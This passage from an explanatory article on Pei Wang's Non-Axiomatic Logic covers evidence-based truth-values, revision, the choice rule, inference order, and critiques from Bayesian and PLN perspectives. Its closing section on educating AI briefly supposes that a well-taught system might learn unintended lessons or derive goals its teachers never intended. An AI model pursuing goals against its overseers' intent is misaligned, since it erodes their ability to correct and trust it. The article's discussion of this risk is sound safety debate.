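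*The Core Logic* does the same calculation with swans, seagulls and robins, and with swimming instead of flying. The result looks like ordinary statistics, but the other rules can now use it as a premise. If the system learns that geese are birds, deduction gives "goose → flyer" ⟨0.67, 0.43⟩. The 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of geese fly. If the system learns that bats fly, abduction gives "bat → bird" ⟨1, 0.30⟩.

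That last conclusion is wrong, but it is easy to correct. An input with a confidence of 0.9 counts as nine units of evidence, while the guess about bats counts as 0.43. If a user enters "bat → bird" ⟨0, 0.9⟩, revision gives ⟨0.05, 0.90⟩. The same arithmetic gives direct statements much more weight than inductive conclusions. Each kind of flying bird adds 0.81 units, so it would take twelve kinds to outweigh a single statement by a user that birds don't fly.

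### Keeping track of evidence

To avoid counting evidence twice, NARS gives each input a serial number, and a conclusion gets the serial numbers of both its premises. If two beliefs share a number, revision doesn't apply. Wang quotes a warning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that otherwise slight evidence for A could strengthen B, which would strengthen A in turn, until the system firmly believed both for no good reason.

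The check is imperfect because each list of serial numbers has a maximum length. With room for four numbers, the system can detect that two beliefs share a parent or grandparent, but it may miss a more distant link. It will therefore count some evidence twice. Wang accepts this as a consequence of limited memory and thinks that people make the same mistake.

Wang deliberately gives two sightings of the same swan separate serial numbers, so they count as two pieces of evidence. Someone who lives on an island with one black swan should expect the next swan they see to be black, even if they know that most swans elsewhere are white. The frequency of "swans are black" therefore measures how often the system meets a black swan, rather than how many swans are black.

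In *Inference Rules*, Wang shows what happens when three beliefs don't fit together. The system receives a → b and b → c as positive statements, which suggest a → c by deduction. But it also receives a strong denial of a → c. After the beliefs have interacted, all three have changed:

| Statement | Input | After inference |
|---|---|---|
| a → b | ⟨1, 0.6⟩ | ⟨0.86, 0.64⟩ |
| b → c | ⟨1, 0.3⟩ | ⟨0.47, 0.48⟩ |
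| a → c | ⟨0, 0.8⟩ | ⟨0.05, 0.81⟩ |

These numbers follow from the formulas. Abduction from a → c and b → c produces 0.24 units of evidence against a → b, which changes little because it already had 1.5 units in its favour. Induction from a → c and a → b produces 0.48 units against b → c, more than the 0.43 units it started with, so its frequency falls below one half. Deduction adds a little positive evidence to a → c. The belief with the least support changes the most, although the system has no rule for identifying the faulty belief. Each revised belief now has all three serial numbers in its evidential base, so the system can't merge the same evidence again and the process stops.

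### Choosing an answer

When a question has several possible answers, the choice rule picks one. For a yes-or-no question such as "do birds fly?", the candidates are beliefs about the same statement that revision could not merge, usually because their evidence overlaps. The rule picks the one with the highest confidence, regardless of its frequency.

A question such as "what is a kind of bird?" is harder, because the candidates are different statements. Suppose the system holds "robin → bird" ⟨1.0, 0.8⟩ and "penguin → bird" ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩. The first has the higher frequency and the second the higher confidence. Wang combines the two numbers into an expectation, which predicts how often future evidence will confirm the statement:

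e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

The formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.90 for robin and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.86 for penguin, so the system answers "robin". It moves the frequency towards 0.5, the point of no preference, and moves it further when confidence is lower. The result is also the midpoint of the frequency interval. If all the evidence about two candidates is negative, the system chooses the one with lower confidence, because there is less evidence against it.

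In terms of evidence, the expectation is (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k). With k = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that the next trial succeeds. The value of k can change which answer the system chooses. In an example from *The Core Logic*, one answer has passed both of its tests and another has passed five out of six. With k = 1, the expectations are 0.83 and 0.79, so the system chooses the first answer. With k = 10, they are 0.58 and 0.63, so it chooses the second, which has passed more tests.

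If no belief answers the question, the system works backwards. For example, if the question is whether geese swim and the system has the belief that geese are birds, it derives the question of whether birds swim, because the answer to that could be used to answer the original question by deduction. Wang needs little extra work to define these backward rules, because swapping a conclusion with a premise always leads to another rule of NAL-1. The table of backward rules is therefore the same as the table of forward rules without the truth-values.

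### The order of steps matters

The same premises can lead to different truth-values, depending on which ones the system combines first. Suppose it has the premises a → b ⟨0.5, 0.9⟩, b → c ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and c → d ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and is working out the truth-value of a → d.

- Starting from the left, a → b and b → c give a → c ⟨0.5, 0.41⟩. Adding c → d gives a → d ⟨0.5, 0.18⟩.
- Starting from the right, b → c and c → d give b → d ⟨1, 0.81⟩. Adding a → b gives a → d ⟨0.5, 0.36⟩.

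Both orders give the same frequency, but one gives twice the confidence of the other, because deduction multiplies the frequencies into the confidence at every step. If we start from the left, the 0.5 lowers the confidence in the first step and, because it also lowers the intermediate conclusion's frequency, again in the second. For any chain of three links, the confidence from starting at the left divided by the confidence from starting at the right equals the first link's frequency divided by the last link's. It is therefore better to leave the end with the lower frequency until last.

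If the system follows both paths, it can't merge the results because they have the same evidential base, so the choice rule takes the more confident one. But a system short of time may follow only the worse path and give a less confident answer than its knowledge allows. Wang regards both results as valid, since a truth-value reflects evidence collected in a particular way. This fits poorly with the idea that a conclusion sums up the evidence in its premises, because both paths start from the same three premises.

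### What changed after 2006

The formulas in this section did not change between the two books. Wang's 2010 specification has the same functions as the books for revision, expectation and all five rules in the table above. The 2006 book also set the frequency to 0.5 when there is no evidence, a convention that the specification leaves out. This makes no practical difference because NARS doesn't store statements without evidence.

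In the next layer, NAL-2, one rule derives "S is similar to P" from "S is similar to M" and "M is similar to P". Wang described this step as another form of deduction in *First-Order Inference*, the 2006 chapter on this layer, but by 2010 he called it resemblance.

In NAL-1 the choice rule compares only truth-values, but in 2021 Wang described it as also using simplicity and other factors, so a simpler answer may be chosen even if its expectation is slightly lower. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang refers readers to the 2025 edition for the current definitions.

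## How well does the logic stand up to its critics?

NAL differs so much from other logics in its language, semantics and inference rules that some logicians are reluctant to call it a logic. Logicians also traditionally want a logic to be sound, meaning that every conclusion it derives is true, and complete, meaning that it can derive every truth. If "true" means matching the facts, NAL is neither, because induction and abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and there is always something the system hasn't learned yet.

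### Soundness and completeness

In the last chapter of the 2013 World Scientific book, Wang accepts this and argues that no intelligent system can or should be sound and complete in the usual sense. He redefines both words in terms of evidence:

- Soundness: each belief's truth-value correctly measures how far the system's experience supports it.
- Completeness: for every kind of evidential support that intelligence needs, some inference process captures it.

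Wang argues that NAL has both properties but doesn't prove it. He thinks a formal proof is impossible because there is no fully specified model to check the system's beliefs against. His argument for soundness starts from the input, whose truth-values measure evidence by definition. Every derived belief gets its truth-value from its premises, through a function designed to measure evidence. If each function works as designed, the whole system is sound. It can still make false predictions, but always on the basis of some evidence.

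The argument is weakest where it assumes that the functions are correct, which Wang has not proved. The order of steps can also change a conclusion's confidence. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, because two different numbers can't both correctly measure what the system's experience supports.

Wang compares the question of whether his logic is complete to the Church–Turing thesis, which equates what people informally call "computable" with what a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove the thesis because the informal notion has no formal definition, and neither does "intelligent reasoning". He therefore proposes a standard that is easier to check: given suitable experience, the rules should be able to derive every sentence that Narsese can express. He argues that NAL-1 meets this standard because its rules cover every way of linking two terms through a third, but admits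 that completeness is less obvious once the logic includes compound terms.

This standard would expose a missing rule, for example if users can enter a type of sentence that the system can never produce. But it doesn't ensure that the system reaches a conclusion whenever the evidence supports it.

### The case for probability

Probability theory is the main rival to NAL as an account of how to reason under uncertainty. One argument for probability theory uses "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone believes "it will rain" and "it will not rain" each to degree 0.6. They are willing to pay 60 cents each for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar, whatever the weather. Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability to rule out such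 losses.

Wang took this into account when he designed the expectation formula in 2001. He treats expectation as a betting rate and requires the rates for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Negation changes the frequency from f to 1 − f and leaves the confidence c unchanged, so the two expectations are c(f − 0.5) + 0.5 and c(0.5 − f) + 0.5, which always add up to 1.

With three possible outcomes, the protection fails. Suppose a bag contains red, blue and green balls, and the system has seen one draw, a red ball. With k = 1, its expectation is 0.75 for red and 0.25 for each of the others. These add up to 1.25, so the system would pay $1.25 for three tickets, one for each color, that together return exactly $1. The excess shrinks as evidence accumulates, to five cents after nine draws. The system loses money only if someone offers it that set of bets. Wang's general answer is that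 consistency is worth pursuing, but an open system with limited resources can't always achieve it.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raise a different problem in the 2010 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. They criticise rule-based methods for handling uncertainty because of three properties:

- Locality: a rule applies whenever its premises hold, whatever else the system knows.
- Detachment: the system can use a conclusion without considering how it got there.
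- Truth-functionality: the uncertainty of a conclusion depends only on the numbers attached to its parts.

Wang concedes that NAL has these properties in a certain sense, and that some of the problems occur in it. He denies that any of them is fatal, and thinks a system with insufficient knowledge and resources cannot avoid this type of method.

Combining deduction with abduction can go wrong, as a standard example about wet grass shows. Suppose NARS believes, each with ⟨1, 0.9⟩, that rain makes the grass wet, that the sprinkler makes the grass wet, and that the sprinkler was on. It deduces that the grass is wet, ⟨1, 0.81⟩, and then infers by abduction that it rained, ⟨1, 0.42⟩. But the sprinkler is no evidence of rain, and it already accounts for the wet grass. Comparing evidential bases doesn't block the inference, because the three initial beliefs have separate bases.

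A Bayesian network, which represents how variables influence each other, handles this case correctly without any special treatment. In 2001 Wang left this kind of inference, known as "explaining away", to memory and control. A candidate operation for NAL-9, called "doubt", lowers a belief's confidence, which revision can never do. NARS could use "doubt" to withdraw the conclusion about rain, but only after detecting that the conclusion was suspect.

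### Can a limited system be Bayesian?

A Bayesian reasoner holds one consistent probability distribution over all the statements it considers. When it learns that E is true, it changes its probability for S to the probability it previously gave S conditional on E.

Wang argues that an open system can't work like this. Its input may contain terms it has never seen, which have no place in the existing distribution. Its beliefs rest on different bodies of evidence, and it has no time to recalculate them all from the original data. Some knowledge that a designer can put into the starting distribution can't be added later as evidence. Finally, a single probability, like frequency alone, doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

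Bayesians answer the last point by using a distribution over the possible values of the probability. The online note *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory* (2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses or 800 times in 1,000. Probability theory represents the difference with two distributions that have the same mean but different spreads.

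Wang objects that a probability about a probability presupposes a true value, which an open system can't assume exists. It also leads to a third probability about the second, and so on without end. Confidence avoids this regress because it always changes from c to 1/(2 − c) after another k units of evidence, so no further number is needed to describe its stability.

However, Wang also reports that a method from probability theory gives exactly the same numbers as his logic. The statistician Peter Walley describes uncertainty by a lower and an upper betting rate. Suppose an event has a fixed but unknown chance, the trials are independent, and the starting assumptions about the chance are close to complete ignorance. If the event occurs m times in n trials, Walley's rates are m/(n + s) and (m + s)/(n + s), where s is a constant. When s equals Wang's constant k, these rates are the two ends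 of his frequency interval.

A program using Walley's method only has to store two counts and add to them, so limited memory and time are no obstacle to a probabilistic treatment of a single statement. With many connected statements, exact calculation can take far too long, but approximate methods such as sampling can give a rough answer early and improve it while time remains. These methods use a perfectly consistent distribution as the standard that their answers should approach, but they don't maintain one.

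Wang's argument therefore works against exact Bayesian reasoning about everything, but not against approximate Bayesian reasoning. To show that NAL is better than a Bayesian approximation, someone would have to run both on the same tasks with the same time and memory. Wang's case is stronger when nobody can anticipate what the system will have to reason about, because even an approximation needs a model, which someone or something has to supply.

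### How settled are the formulas?

The deduction formula in Wang's books is not the one he published in 2001. The earlier version was:

f = f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) and c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

From "birds are animals" ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and "tigers are birds" ⟨0, 0.9⟩, the 2001 formula concludes that tigers are not animals, with a confidence of 0.81. The later formula gives a confidence of 0, so nothing follows. Wang used the same general method both times, but changed his mind about what should follow when one premise is true and the other false. The later formula is clearly better here, but the change suggests that the definition of evidence doesn't determine the formulas by itself. Li also replaced most of the truth-value functions in a 2012 variant of NAL, to make more use of probability and classical logic.

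Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), developed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues, depart further from NAL. PLN was designed to reason somewhat like NARS when evidence is scarce and more like a Bayesian when it is plentiful. It gives each term its own probability, such as the chance that a randomly chosen object is a bird, which can improve abduction. In NAL, being an animal is as much evidence for being a bird as having feathers is, since birds have both properties. PLN can treat feathers as stronger evidence because they are rarer.

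These probabilities depend on context, however. Goertzel (2024) points out in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday human life but less probable in cosmic physics.

Goertzel compared PLN and NARS when PLN has very little information about its term probabilities. He simplified PLN's formulas by hand for this case and worked through one example each of deduction, induction and abduction. For each conclusion, he multiplied confidence by strength, PLN's counterpart of frequency. For NARS, he used the 2001 deduction formula and k = 0.5. The last column below shows the same calculation with the formulas from Wang's books and k = 1.

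| Rule | Premises | PLN | NARS, as Goertzel calculated it | NAL, with the books' formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | ⟨0.6, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.7, 0.9⟩ | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | ⟨0.6, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.7, 0.9⟩ | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | ⟨0.5, 0.7⟩ and ⟨0.4, 0.6⟩ | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

The close match for deduction and induction disappears when one uses the books' formulas. It also depends on which PLN formula one picks, since an alternative deduction formula in Goertzel's paper gives 0.232. Multiplying the two numbers also hides differences, because the product is 0 for any statement with a frequency of 0, whether the system has one piece of evidence against it or a thousand. Goertzel notes that the match doesn't hold for strength or confidence separately, and that the systems usually disagree strongly once the term probabilities are well known. The comparison therefore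 gives little independent support to the formulas in the 2013 book.

Wang has a general objection to applying probability formulas to truth-values like NAL's. The values come from separate bodies of evidence and needn't fit into one consistent distribution, so the formulas have no justification. The same would be true of PLN whenever it estimates its probabilities separately. Its standard deduction formula is:

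s(A→C) = s(A→B) · s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) · (s(C) − s(B) · s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B))

Suppose a system estimates that half of all objects are B and that 70% of Bs are C. At least 35% of all objects must then be C. If the system separately estimates that only 20% are C, and that no A is a B, the formula gives "A → C" a probability of −0.3. A program can check for inconsistent inputs, but it then needs another way to resolve the conflict. This particular conflict can't arise in NAL because NAL has no term probabilities, but for the same reason NAL can't distinguish a rare property from a common one.

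### What users have found

In *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022), Kotaro Funakoshi proposes a related logic and makes three criticisms of NAL. First, NAL can connect beliefs only if their symbols match or it already has a belief that two terms are similar, so it handles unfamiliar wording poorly. Second, its control method is too simple to avoid useless inferences and reach significant results in time. Third, Narsese has many kinds of arrow, some of which rest on doubtful distinctions. For example, one arrow marks its subject as an individual with nothing below it, such as Tweety the bird, but a particular piece of music can have arrangements below it, each with its own performances and recordings.

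Funakoshi would represent terms as embeddings, which place related terms close together in a mathematical space, and train the control system by trial and error. The proposal includes three arguments analysed by hand but no quantitative test, so it is not yet clear how much these changes would help.

The logic's notation, Narsese, is another obstacle. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) presents a language with English keywords and a compiler that translates it into Narsese. The compiler passed all 106 of its tests, and 12 sample programs produced exactly the same output as hand-written Narsese. In a comparison of 15 programs, DriftScript needed 8 different symbols instead of 20, but 68% more characters. Brady didn't measure whether people find it easier to read.

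These results concern the translation rather than the logic, but Brady also gives examples of NARS programs. In one, the system twice observes food, a grabbing action and then possession of the food. It forms a rule from this and later uses the action when its goal is to get food. For plans with several steps, Brady warns that success depends on the time available, which concepts get priority and the threshold for acting.

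Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, used a much larger set of problems, taking 1,000 reasoning problems in English from an existing collection. Of these, 400 need one or two steps, 300 need three to five, and 300 need six to nine. A program translated formal versions of the problems into Narsese and ran them in OpenNARS for Applications, an implementation of NARS. After 20 inference cycles, it submitted the question and converted the frequency of the answer into a label. A frequency of 0.5 or more counted as "true", 0.05 or less as "false", and anything else, including no answer, as "uncertain".

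Gabriel and Wang kept a problem in the collection only if NARS gave the expected label, so NARS scores 100% by construction and the collection doesn't test it. They don't report how many problems they discarded. The labels also ignore confidence, so evenly split evidence counts as "true". Some translations change the meaning of a sentence. For example, "If A, then B or C" becomes two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C".

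Gabriel and Wang also trained a small language model to predict the labels directly from the English text. They call its behaviour encouraging but give no scores, and the model doesn't use NARS. Wang's list of papers includes applications at Cisco and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers combined NARS with other techniques. We can't tell from such a project's success alone how much the logic contributed.

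### Can education make an AI good?

Wang ends the 2013 book with a brief claim that adaptive systems are morally neutral, because their design doesn't restrict their initial goals and those goals don't fully determine what they do later. He thinks whether such a system helps or harms people will depend mainly on its upbringing. He expects "how to raise a good AI" to become an important field of research, with basics that may be the same as in human education.

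Wang returned to the subject in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), a paper written with Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson. He summarises its message as being that education is the most important way to make artificial general intelligence safe.

The strongest objection, which comes from Wang's own account of NARS, is that a machine might not learn what its human teachers intend. Wang expects an AI's beliefs and concepts to differ from a human's because its body and senses give it different experiences. Human teachers can rely on children having bodies and needs much like their own, but a machine without them might draw quite different conclusions from the same lesson.

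The design isn't entirely neutral either. Designers can implant knowledge for safety, and they set the threshold a goal must pass before the system pursues it, which affects how cautious the system is. Wang says that social experience strongly influences a system's goals without completely determining them, so even a well-taught system could derive goals that its teachers never intended.
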